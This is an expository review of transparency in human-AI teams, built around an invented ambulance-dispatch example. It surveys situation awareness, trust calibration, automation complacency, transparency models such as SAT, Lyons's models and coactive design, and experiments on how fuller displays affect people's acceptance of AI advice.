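# Transparency of decision-making in human-AI teams

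## Human-AI teams and what transparency means in them

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems whose actions depend on each other as they work toward a shared goal. Researchers study such teams in military aviation, air traffic control, search and rescue, medicine and software development. Transparency in a team means making information about one member's state, reasons and plans available to the other members. Most of the research concerns what the AI should show the operator, the person who works with or supervises it, while a smaller part concerns what the AI needs to know about the operator.

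An invented case shows how transparency can be missing in both directions, from the AI to the human and from the human to the AI. A dispatcher in an ambulance control room works with an AI that proposes routes. A call comes in from the far side of a river, and the AI proposes sending the nearest ambulance over the east bridge, arriving in nine minutes. A minute earlier, a police officer phoned the dispatcher to say that the bridge was closed. The screen shows only the proposed route and arrival time, so the dispatcher cannot see which other roads the AI considered or whether its map has the bridge as open. The AI's data may be out of date, or they may be newer than the officer's call, and the police may already be letting ambulances across. The AI has no record of the officer's call. If the dispatcher overrides the proposal, which means cancelling it or replacing it with another decision,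 and sends the ambulance round by the motorway, the AI records a different route without a reason. It then proposes the same bridge for the next ambulance.

### Team or tool

In the control room, the AI's next proposal depends on where the dispatcher sent the last ambulance, and the dispatcher's next decision depends on that proposal. This mutual dependence makes them a team. A dispatcher working from a paper street map is not in a team with it, because the map stays the same whatever the dispatcher does. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) calls interdependence required when a member lacks the knowledge or ability to do the job alone, and opportunistic when working jointly is merely more effective. Interdependence is required in the ambulance case, since the dispatcher cannot compare hundreds of routes in a few seconds and the AI cannot answer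 the phone.

In the research literature the line is less firm. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, read 252 papers on human-AI teaming and excluded 111 of them because they used the phrase only for the performance of a system that included people and AI, without describing the set-up further. The 53 experimental papers left after all the exclusions covered five types of team. In one paper a person and an AI used face recognition to decide who could enter a restricted building, and in another two people and an AI flew a photographic reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over freely from one type to another. Verhagen's experiments give some support to that doubt, since the effects of transparency varied with how much the person and the AI depended on each other.

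Differences in vocabulary are a smaller obstacle. Older studies write "automation" or "agent" where newer ones write "AI". In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) note that the literature uses the two older terms interchangeably. The usual definition of automation, technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, covers the ambulance router as well as an autopilot.

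### Situation awareness and mental models

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses a definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. The dispatcher perceives that the bridge is closed and that an ambulance is two streets away from it. Comprehension means connecting the two facts and seeing that the crew cannot follow the proposed route. Projection adds that the crew will have to turn round and will reach the patient late. A dispatcher who writes down the phone call but never connects it with the line on the screen has only the first level. A meta-analysis by Endsley found 47 studies, in a variety of fields, in which situation awareness predicted people's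 performance.

The National Academies define team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. The control room team falls short of this because the member who knows about the bridge is not the one who computes routes. Such mismatches are likely because people and AI systems take in the world through different sensors and inputs. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) applies the three levels to the AI as well, and counts human instructions, preferences and behaviour among the things an AI has to perceive. If a relevant human signal never enters the system, its later stages cannot use it, so the ambulance router can calculate travel times correctly and still send a crew to a closed bridge.

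A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and when it fails. It builds up over weeks of use, whereas situation awareness changes by the minute. The dispatcher may have learned that the AI takes road closures from the highway authority's data feed, which runs 15 minutes late. If a road closed a minute ago, the dispatcher then has an obvious reason to doubt the route, because the AI may not have the closure yet. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) describes how mental models support situation awareness by directing attention to the information that matters and providing the means to interpret it. Endsley also explains that good mental models of AI are hard to maintain because systems built by machine learning have no written rules for users to study, and some keep changing after users have worked out how they behave. According to research she cites,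 people readily form inaccurate models of AI systems and keep them even when corrected.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's output, which for the dispatcher means sending the ambulance where the AI proposes. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent that last step, as when an operator trusts an automated aid but has no time to switch it on. Another operator may distrust the aid but have to use it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible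 AI* (2025) lists saving time or effort, alongside trust, as a reason people rely on a system. A trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of whether someone relied on an AI at the right moments.

Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Older papers call them misuse and disuse. Lee and See describe a case of overreliance on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe underreliance in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. The dispatcher could make either error. Following the AI's advice to cross a closed bridge would be overreliance, while refusing to use the bridge after the police had opened it to ambulances would be underreliance.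 Nothing on the screen helps the dispatcher tell which situation applies.

The goal, then, is for people to accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) explicitly contrasts this goal with maximum acceptance. Overall accuracy can hide the difference between the two. If the router is right 95 times in 100 and the dispatcher accepts every proposal, the pair scores 95 per cent even though the dispatcher has caught none of the five errors. Careful studies therefore count responses to right and wrong advice separately. The matching standard for trust is calibration, which is how closely a person's trust corresponds to what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls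 short of them distrust.

### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, described how a system that rarely fails can leave its supervisor less able to step in when it does. Endsley later generalized this problem as the automation conundrum: the more automation a system contains, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

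Several processes work together here. An operator who has seen many good routes has little reason to examine the next one and monitors less closely, which researchers call complacency. Awareness also comes partly from doing the work. Planning routes by hand requires a dispatcher to know where every ambulance is, whereas approving finished routes does not. Skills also fade without practice. And people judge their own awareness poorly, so they do not know when to look more closely. Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's perceived awareness and objective measures of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent believed that the Autopilot driving system improved their situation awareness, and 45 per cent reported that it made them more complacent.

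The experimental evidence supports most of this, with complications. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) cites an experiment in which people detected more of an aid's failures when the aid was less reliable, though they still detected fewer errors than people doing the task by hand. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, varied how much work the aid took over. They gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task with 30 pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. For half the students, the aid resolved these conflicts by ordering one aircraft to climb, while for the other half it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the decision to the student. Both versions missed the same six conflicts, so the experiment tested the effect of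 the amount of automation but not of reliability. Students with the highlighting aid were faster to resolve the conflicts it had missed.

In the same experiment, students resolved more of the missed conflicts when their trust was above their own average, whereas an earlier experiment by the same group found that rising trust slowed people down. Complacency is evidently more complicated than an excess of trust. Griffiths and colleagues also summarise a meta-analysis in which more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload but worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. They note that some studies found no such decline.

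AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task with little human direction, put their users in a similar position. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them, and agents that produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them. Some experienced developers treat an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. The work is a position paper, and part of its evidence on agents comes from users' self-reports, but the mechanism is the one Bainbridge described.

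Transparency is an attractive remedy because it might let the operator keep up without giving up the automation. Van de Merwe and colleagues discuss this hope as a "free lunch". Earlier findings give it mixed support. According to research cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is more likely when a reliable aid comes with no explanation of its behaviour. But *Understanding Is Key* (2018), a study of railway signallers working with real automation, found that those who understood the system better and trusted it more were more content to leave it unmonitored and intervened less. They may have been right to do so if the automation was performing well, but the finding suggests that understanding a system can lead an operator to watch it less.

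### Senses of transparency

In engineering, "transparency" has two opposite meanings, which Van de Merwe and colleagues distinguish as "seeing through" a system and "seeing into" it. A remote-controlled robot is transparent in the first sense when its operator can perceive and handle the distant surroundings as if no machine stood in between, so the best design is one the operator does not notice. Transparency in the second sense requires a noticeable machine that displays what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. An ambulance router that quietly passed on the dispatcher's orders would be transparent in the first sense, but only the second helps with the bridge, and the second is the sense that matters for teams.

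The National Academies divide transparency into two components by time. Display transparency gives people a real-time understanding of the AI's actions, which supports situation awareness. Explainability gives them, in retrospect, the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. When decisions are urgent, the committee expects people to depend on the display, while explanations mainly improve their mental model for later decisions. When there is time to read, both can affect the current decision. Researchers disagree about these roles. Some argue that live displays are more necessary for systems that learn, because operators' mental models go out of date. Others reply that people under pressure have no attention to spare for evaluating an AI, so they need the information beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in a review.

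Verhagen instead distinguishes disclosing information, which he calls transparency, from clarifying it, which he calls explainability. Disclosure answers "what?" questions, while clarification answers "how?" and "why?" by giving causes and connecting pieces of information. In his example, a rescue robot working with a firefighter after an earthquake discloses its goal of saving injured children first. From that alone, the firefighter might conclude that the area contains many children and few adults. The robot clarifies the goal by linking it to the norm that the most vulnerable come first. Clarification supplies the meaning that the person would otherwise have to work out, with some effort and risk of error.

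These two divisions do not coincide, since a live display can include reasons and a report written after the event can be a bare log. Usage also varies. Van de Merwe and colleagues count the "why" as part of transparency, while Verhagen assigns it to explanation. A finding that "transparency improved performance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the operators saw. For teams, it is more convenient to use transparency in the wide sense, covering state, reasons and plans, and explanation as the narrower term for information that makes clear why the AI reached a particular decision or recommendation.

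The ambulance case shows that a system can disclose a great deal without clarifying its decision. Suppose a new screen in the control room lists the forty routes the AI compared, the current speed on every stretch of road, a score for each route to two decimal places and the names of all the data feeds. Every item is accurate, and the dispatcher can now see which roads the AI considered. But the east bridge route still ranks first, and the dispatcher still cannot tell whether the AI took the closure into account. The dispatcher would learn more from one line explaining that the bridge route ranks first because the highway authority's feed, last updated twenty minutes ago, lists the bridge as open. The dispatcher could then compare that with a phone call from one minute ago and choose the motorway.

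An explanation for a recommendation helps only if it is true. A conventional routing program can take its explanation directly from the calculation that ranked the routes. A language model writes its reasons as text, and Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale may make people more likely to accept a recommendation even if it doesn't identify the recommendation's real basis.

The dispatcher can likewise share both decisions and reasons with the AI. When the dispatcher chooses the motorway, the AI learns the decision. If the dispatcher also marks the bridge as closed on the shared map, the AI learns the reason and can keep the next ambulance off the bridge too. In 2022, the National Academies still listed the value of making the human teammate transparent to the AI among the open research questions.

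## What each side needs to know about the other

In the ambulance case, the facts each side lacked are easy to see afterwards. But the system's designers must decide what the screen displays and what the dispatcher can enter before anyone knows which fact will be missing. Several researchers have developed general models to guide that decision, mostly with military robots and unmanned vehicles in mind.

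### Actions, reasons and forecasts

Operators sometimes doubted an agent's actions because they could not tell what state it was in or why it was acting that way. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) addresses this problem with the SAT model, which sorts what an interface should show into three levels. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the agent considered. Level 3 is the agent's projection of what will happen, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the projection.

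The levels mirror perception, comprehension and projection, Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Their content also draws on a standard way of describing software agents by their beliefs about the world, the goals they could pursue and the goals they have committed to. Another influence was Lee and See, who traced trust in automation to knowledge of its purpose, process and performance.

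In the control room, level 1 is the route drawn across the east bridge, level 2 would be the reason that route ranks first, and level 3 is the arrival time of nine minutes, with a range around it. The dispatcher's original screen showed level 1 and only part of level 3, because it gave the arrival time without a range.

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues regard theirs as separate aspects, not all of which an operator always needs. They suggest that the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough when time is short. The bridge example shows the risk. A dispatcher who sees only the route and the projected nine minutes, as this advice allows, misses a fact that belongs to level 2, which covers the system's reasons. Leaving out the reasons is safe when the operator has no outside information that could contradict them, but the designer can rarely be sure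 of that.

The model is meant to help operators calibrate their trust, so an operator should trust an agent less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. Chen and colleagues classify the possible outcomes by whether the agent is right and how the operator responds. Four are the familiar combinations of accepting or rejecting right or wrong advice. In the fifth, the operator rejects wrong advice but chooses a replacement that is also wrong. A dispatcher makes this error by rejecting the closed east bridge and sending the crew to a second bridge that is also closed. An operator therefore needs enough information to find a better option as well as to spot a bad one.

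More information also means more reading, which the 2014 report expects to increase the operator's workload. It proposes having the agent do some of the operator's calculations, such as estimating the chance that a plan will succeed, and combining the results in simple graphics.

### Making the levels run both ways

By 2018 the Army researchers had decided that the original model was too static and too one-sided for agents that could learn and change their plans. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) revises the model, first by linking its three levels to each other. A new plan changes which constraints matter and what outcomes to expect, and when a prediction fails, the agent reconsiders its plan. In the paper's example, a vehicle has to visit a tree and then a sign, but gets stuck in a mud puddle on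 the way to the sign. Its position no longer matches its prediction, so getting out of the mud becomes its goal, and its reasoning and forecast change too. If the display updated only the vehicle's position, it would still show the operator the old goal.

In bidirectional transparency, the person and the agent each share their goals, reasoning and projections. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, by Holder, Huang and colleagues, defines it as the ability of both to access the information they need about the team and their interdependent work, understand it, and project its implications. The argument for it is that each side's contribution depends on the other's reasons. Suppose an agent reports that its plan respects constraints x, y and z. The operator knows from an intelligence report, which the agent lacks, that z does not matter, and tells the agent to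 ignore it. The operator needed the agent's reasons to realise that z was making the plan worse, and a way to reply to do anything about it.

Human and agent inform each other, but the human has more authority. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give the human a "privileged loop" into the agent's decisions, through which the person can change the plan, question the reasoning or correct the forecast at any time. Each level on the display should therefore have a matching control. For example, a dispatcher who sees "bridge open" under the route should be able to change it to "closed" in the same place.

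There is little evidence for this half of the model. The three research programmes that prompted the revision tested what agents showed to people, and the model's case for transparency from people to agents is an argument about what teams need. The closest thing to a test was a robotic pack mule that displayed its estimate of what its squad was doing. The researchers also proposed a chat box for operators, which would have required either extensive operator training or an agent that could process ordinary language. Language models can now do this, but Holder and colleagues still found far fewer studies of transparency from the person to the AI than from the AI to the person.

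### What the machine shows of its view of the person

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had already divided the problem differently, into what a robot should convey about itself and its surroundings and what it should convey about its understanding of the human. The first part has four components, which he calls models:

- The intentional model covers why the robot exists and the broad principles it follows, including whether and when it may override a human instruction.
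- The task model covers its current task, goal, progress, capabilities and errors.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions.
- The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits, and how they affect its performance.

Lyons justifies these with cases from search and rescue. If a drone hovers over one spot for a long time, this makes sense to an operator who knows it is checking victims for signs of life, but suggests a fault if the drone should be returning to base. Another robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can take over more of the navigation after learning that someone has compromised the ground sensors. A third robot climbs to avoid hostile forces, and its sensors work less well at that height. In each case the operator needs to know something about both the robot and the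 situation.

People can learn much of this in training, so it does not all have to be on a screen. The dispatcher, for example, could learn in training that road closures reach the AI 15 minutes late. Lyons expects training to convey the robot's purpose and its methods of analysis. He advises caution about experiments in which novices use a robot briefly, because a deep understanding of the robot could change how much people rely on it.

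The second part has two models. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which tasks and how much autonomy the robot currently has, and the human state model covers the person's workload, emotions and fatigue. In both, the robot shows the person information about themselves. In bidirectional transparency in the 2018 sense, the dispatcher tells the AI why the motorway is better, whereas Lyons would have the AI show the dispatcher what it has concluded. If the screen read "dispatcher prefers motorway routes", the dispatcher would see that the AI had drawn the wrong lesson from the override. Such a display matters more when the machine acts on its conclusions, because a person who cannot see them has no chance to dispute them. Lyons describes, for example, car systems under development that detect when a driver is tired and take control if necessary.

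### Deriving requirements from who depends on whom

Whereas the models of Chen and Lyons start with a list of things worth knowing about an agent, *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts with the work and identifies who depends on whom at each step. Where one member depends on another, it looks for three properties, in people as well as machines. Observability means that others can see the relevant parts of a member's status and knowledge. Predictability means that others can rely on a member's actions when planning their own. Directability means that members can influence each other's behaviour through orders, suggestions or warnings.

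The method produces a table in which a designer breaks the job into subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills and resources each one requires. The designer then considers different ways of staffing each subtask, with one member performing it and the others supporting, and colours the cells. For the performer, green means able to do it alone, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means no ability. For a supporter, green means that help would make the work more efficient, yellow means that it would make the result more reliable, orange means that the performer cannot manage without it, and red means unable to help.

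A small robot from earlier research by Terrence Fong shows how requirements follow from the colours. The robot can avoid obstacles but is not fully reliable at judging whether it could drive through one, so its cell is yellow. A person can judge this from a picture, so the supporter's cell is yellow too. If the designer decides to use that help, the person has to see the obstacle (observability), the person's answer has to change what the robot does (directability), and the robot has to ask before it goes on (predictability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that showed a photograph of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

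Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 competition in which 26 teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a slow network connection. One task was to pick up a hose. The team tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements as a script and replaying it. But the robot could not check its own grip, and the operator could not check it during the replay either. After many failures, the team had the system show the operator each movement before the robot made it. The operator could now see a mistake coming but could only abort and write a new script. The version that worked let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. The team used 50 scripts during its five hose runs, and only half ran without intervention. Eight of the 50 failed, and the operator recovered each time.

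The team finished first, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the design method, because the teams also differed in their software, operators and much else. The series of failed fixes is better evidence, because the same people changed one property at a time. Those failures suggest that seeing what a machine is about to do is of limited use to an operator who cannot change it.

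### The task, the AI and the teamwork

In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley extends her account of situation awareness to the taskwork, the agent and the teamwork. In the control room, the taskwork covers the patient, the roads and the ambulances. Awareness of the agent means knowing what the AI is doing and how well it is working, and awareness of the teamwork means knowing who is handling what. SAT deals mainly with the agent, but a dispatcher could understand the AI perfectly and still not know that a colleague had already sent an ambulance.

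According to the National Academies, people and AI systems both need an up-to-date picture of the task environment, their teammates and themselves. Operators could learn fixed duties once, but if the AI and the person can hand tasks back and forth during a shift, they need to keep checking who is doing what. Monitoring themselves helps them recognize when they may need to hand over work or get help. A dispatcher who notices their fatigue can pass work on, and an AI that tracks its performance can alert someone when it is near its limits. The committee adds that this kind of self-awareness does not imply consciousness.

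Team members do not all need the same information. Endsley uses "shared situation awareness" to mean agreement on the part of the situation that matters to more than one role. In the committee's example, an air operations officer needs to know how weather affects flights, while an army officer needs to know how it affects troops and supply vehicles. Each may sometimes need the other's view, so the committee suggests shared displays with filters that people can switch on and off. The committee does not specify how much people and AI systems need to share, but expects this to depend on the task and on how often duties move between them.

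### The requirements for the control room

Together, the models give seven kinds of information that each side might need to pass to the other. The table shows them for the call from across the river, with a few invented details.

| | What the dispatcher must see of the AI | What the AI must see of the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | Its map has the east bridge as open, from a record 20 minutes old | The dispatcher has just had a police report that the bridge is closed |
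| **Goal** | The earliest arrival for this patient | The earliest arrival, while keeping one ambulance free on the near side of the river |
| **Reasons** | The bridge route ranks first because the bridge counts as open | The dispatcher chose the motorway because of the closure |
| **Forecast** | Nine minutes by the bridge, fourteen by the motorway | The bridge will probably stay closed for an hour |
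| **Confidence** | How likely it is that the record is still right, and how far the arrival time could slip | Whether the officer was standing at the bridge or passing on a rumour |
| **Limits** | Closures arrive 15 minutes late, and phone calls never arrive | The dispatcher cannot compare hundreds of routes and is handling two other calls |
| **Division of work** | The AI ranks routes and waits for approval before sending a crew | The dispatcher will deal with closures reported by phone and expects the AI to reroute other ambulances |

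The first four rows come from SAT and its revision, and most of the last two come from Lyons and Endsley. SAT puts confidence in level 3, but it deserves its own row because a team can be unsure of more than forecasts. The National Academies distinguish uncertainty about the data, what the data mean, what will happen, and whether a chosen action will work. The dispatcher might be sure that the police closed the bridge but unsure whether the closure applies to ambulances. A single percentage beside the route wouldn't show which of these was uncertain.

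The right-hand column is harder to fill. The dispatcher can type in a closure in a few seconds but is unlikely to stop to report being overloaded, and an AI that infers overload from slow responses may be wrong. Some of the information in the column is also useful only if the AI can use it. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues say their two-way model is most relevant to agents that can learn from, or at least understand, human input. If the router has no setting for keeping an ambulance in reserve, telling it about that goal will not change its next proposal.

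Holder and colleagues describe how designers used this kind of map for an AI that does the work of a junior cyber-security analyst. The designers listed what information the AI would need and produce at each of the three levels, and where that information was uncertain. They then examined how a person would have to interact with the AI to reach the same levels of understanding, and used the result to design the interface.

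### Choosing what to show

A table with fourteen cells can help a designer notice an omission, but it doesn't show which cells matter most, and the SAT levels and Lyons's six models don't rank their contents either. Chen and colleagues say the choice of information depends on context. The National Academies compared several such lists and concluded that researchers still needed to find out which information is most valuable to show in real time.

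Experiments have been slow to settle this, partly because researchers have defined the same levels of transparency differently. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) compared five studies, only some of which used SAT to define their displays. All five added the agent's reasons at the second level, but they added different information at the third. Selkowitz and colleagues added an icon for the predicted use of resources, Mercado and colleagues added uncertainty, such as a statement that the effect of fog on speed was unknown, and Wright and colleagues added how long ago the agent had received its information. Findings on whether the "high" level of transparency helped therefore refer to different information in each of these three cases.

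Supplying every kind of information leaves the reader to find the piece that matters. The National Academies borrow the term "soliloquies" for explanations that reproduce an AI's entire chain of reasoning and are longer than people want. Even a small addition can do harm. In the first of two experiments by Wright and colleagues, giving a short reason for changing a convoy's route, such as dense fog ahead, reduced complacent behaviour, but adding how old the information was brought most of the complacency back.

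That appears to conflict with the control room example, where the dispatcher needs to know how old the road data is. The difference may be that the convoy's operators could do little with such information. They had nothing of their own to compare with the agent's information about the new route, and they could not tell whether an hour-old fog report still held. The dispatcher can compare the age of the road record with that of the phone call. The same fact can help or distract, depending on what the person already knows and has to decide.

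Johnson and colleagues use this point to answer the overload problem. In their view, the dependencies between team members determine what is pertinent, and a designer should provide only enough observability, predictability and directability to support those dependencies. For the ambulance call, the analysis would go roughly as follows. The AI compares routes well and the dispatcher cannot help with that in the time available, so the display does not need the scores of forty alternatives. The AI also keeps track of closures, but it does so late, and the dispatcher sometimes hears of them first. Each can therefore make the other more reliable, so the cells for state and reasons become essential in both directions. The dispatcher has to see the bridge's recorded status and how old that record is, and must be able to correct it. The AI should also warn the dispatcher when its first choice depends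 on an old record. On another night, with two patients and one free ambulance, the goal row would matter most, because the AI can rank routes to both patients but the dispatcher has to decide who comes first.

Verhagen's experiments lend the premise some support, because the effects of transparency varied with interdependence. He also found early evidence that people judge a machine's trustworthiness more accurately when they act jointly with it. Neither finding shows that designers who follow the coactive method choose the right cells. The method requires them to know in advance what each team member can do. A designer who had not considered that the police might phone the control room would have coloured the AI's cell for closures green and left the age of the data off the screen. The colours can also become outdated when a learning system is updated, so the designer has to keep revising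 the table.

Rare needs are the hardest to judge. In the hose task, Johnson's team gave the operator a virtual copy of the robot's arm to drag into position, and the operator used it for 99 per cent of arm commands. For the other 1 per cent, the operator used an older, clumsier control for individual joints. If the team had removed that control as redundant, three of the five runs would have failed.

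One compromise is to keep rarely needed information a click away, as with the filters the National Academies suggest. This works only if the operator knows there is something to look for, and Holder and colleagues note that AI systems are worse than people at recognising when someone needs information they have not requested. The dispatcher can open the list of forty routes after deciding to reject the first one, but the age of the bridge record has to be on the screen before that decision, because it would prompt the dispatcher to look.

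## What happens when a system shows its plans, reasons and forecasts

Suppose the control room gets the better screen, which shows the bridge's recorded status and the age of that record. The designers expect the dispatcher to read this, understand that the AI may not have a record of the closure, trust this proposal less and send the crew by the motorway, so that the patient gets help sooner. Experiments on transparency test parts of this sequence, usually by giving people a basic display or a fuller one and comparing their decisions.

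### Where the chain can break

The screen can supply the right information and leave the patient no better off. A dispatcher with two other callers waiting may never read the line. Another may be reassured by "bridge open" and not notice how old the record is. A third may notice but still accept the route because the AI has been right all week. A fourth may reject the route and choose a motorway that turns out to be blocked.

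More detail can also increase reliance without improving understanding. People may accept a system's advice more readily just because a screen full of reasons looks thorough, whether the advice is right or wrong. An experimenter who records only how often people agree with the system, or how much they say they trust it, cannot tell whether the detail helped people understand the system or only made it look thorough.

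Few experiments measure enough of the steps between transparency and performance to show which one failed. Of the 17 that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, nine measured situation awareness, and only five measured it together with workload and performance. Results can also depend on how situation awareness is measured. In one experiment, fuller information improved participants' answers to questions about the situation but not their ratings of their own awareness, which people tend to judge poorly.

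### Hit rates, correct rejections and bias

The hit rate is the share of right advice that people accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they reject. If there are only two options, so that rejecting wrong advice always means choosing correctly, these two rates determine how often the team is right:

team accuracy = r × hit rate + (1 − r) × correct rejection rate

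Here r is the proportion of advice that is right.

When r is close to 1, the second term is small, so overall accuracy shows little about whether people catch a reliable system's errors. The formula also counts all errors equally, although sending a crew to a closed bridge may be far worse than sending it down a slower road that is open. With more than two options, the formula overstates accuracy, because people can reject a wrong proposal and then choose another wrong option.

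Both rates depend partly on how inclined a person is to agree. Someone who accepts nearly everything will have a high hit rate and a low correct rejection rate, whether or not they can tell good advice from bad. Signal detection theory, a set of methods for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the inclination from the ability. It uses the hit rate and the false acceptance rate, which is 1 minus the correct rejection rate. The function z converts each of them to a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The two measures are then:

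sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Sensitivity is 0 when a person accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and it grows as they get better at telling the two apart. Response bias is 0 when the person is as likely to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice, and negative when they lean towards agreeing.

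### Fuller reasons for choosing a vehicle

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area on each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, weighted differently for each mission. Rain and other conditions along the route changed these values. An aid called the Recommender took all of this into account and proposed a vehicle, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other one. The Recommender was right 75 per cent of the time, and a student who read the display carefully could find its mistakes.

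In half the missions, the display showed how much weight the Recommender gave each measure. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each measure, with a bar graph of the calculation and every adjustment for the conditions. When the Recommender was wrong, it had left out a condition or adjusted for it by the wrong amount. The fuller display showed the mistake as a missing symbol above a bar or a number that did not match the map. A tenth of the missions with correct advice contained harmless mistakes of the same kind, so students could not reject the advice whenever they found one.

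The table gives the results for the 64 students who did not also see confidence labels. The accuracy figures follow from the formula.

| | Basic display | Fuller reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Hit rate** | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| **Correct rejection rate** | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| **Sensitivity (d′)** | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| **Response bias (c)** | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| **Team accuracy** | 81.8% | 86.5% |

(One summary table in the paper prints the two overall hit rates the wrong way round, but the breakdown by condition and the statistical tests agree that the fuller display raised the hit rate.)

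Of every 100 missions, 75 came with right advice and 25 with wrong advice. On the basic display, students accepted about 64 of the 75 and rejected 18 of the 25. With fuller reasons, they accepted about 68 and still rejected 18. The share of correct decisions rose by 4.75 percentage points, 4.5 of which came from accepting good advice. Students also made their correct decisions about a second faster and rated their workload slightly lower.

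The rise in sensitivity shows that the fuller display helped students tell good advice from bad. If they had discriminated no better than before, a hit rate of 0.91 would have come with a correct rejection rate of only about 0.61. But students also became more inclined to agree, so almost none of the benefit went into catching errors.

That leaning wasn't necessarily a mistake, because when three quarters of the advice is right and both kinds of error are equally serious, people are most accurate if they lean towards accepting it. The best value of c is ln[(1 − r)/r] ÷ d′, or about −0.5 for the fuller display, so at −0.40 the students were if anything a little too cautious. The best value changes if accepting wrong advice is the more serious error, as it often is in the work these experiments are meant to represent.

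In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, the same students had chosen correctly 84 per cent of the time. With the basic display, the students and the Recommender together did no better than the students had done in practice, and with the fuller display they did slightly better. This comparison is rough because 20 missions is a short test.

The other 67 students saw a label with each proposal describing the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these meant 90 and 60 per cent, and the labels were accurate. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability, and they did not make fuller reasons any more useful. Students did pay attention to them, agreeing more readily when the label was "highly confident". The hit rate was then 0.91 and the correct rejection rate 0.64, compared with 0.87 and 0.74 when the label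 was "somewhat confident". But the labels did not improve students' ability to tell right proposals from wrong ones, and because each label appeared on half the missions, the shifts in willingness to agree roughly cancelled out.

By the formula, students were right on about 88 per cent of the "highly confident" missions. Accepting every proposal on those missions would have raised this only to 90 per cent, a gain of less than one percentage point over all missions, and would have let through every error that the Recommender made with high confidence. Other researchers, including Pharmer in experiments on ship navigation, have tried ways other than two verbal labels to show people how far to rely on an aid.

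### Experiments in which people caught more errors

Fuller displays have sometimes also helped people reject wrong advice. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants defended a military base with several unmanned vehicles while an agent proposed plans. The basic display showed only the plan, a second added the agent's reasoning, and a third also added projections and their uncertainty. Participants with more information accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones, without taking longer or reporting more workload. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, a similar experiment also found more correct responses.

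The convoy studies in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) contrast more sharply with the vehicle task, because nearly all the improvement in the first study came from catching errors. Sixty participants supervised three vehicles on a set route while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from a commander. An agent called RoboLeader proposed 18 detours to each participant. Six of the proposals were wrong, and the commander's messages contained the information participants needed to recognise them. For example, the agent might propose a detour around a hazard that had since cleared.

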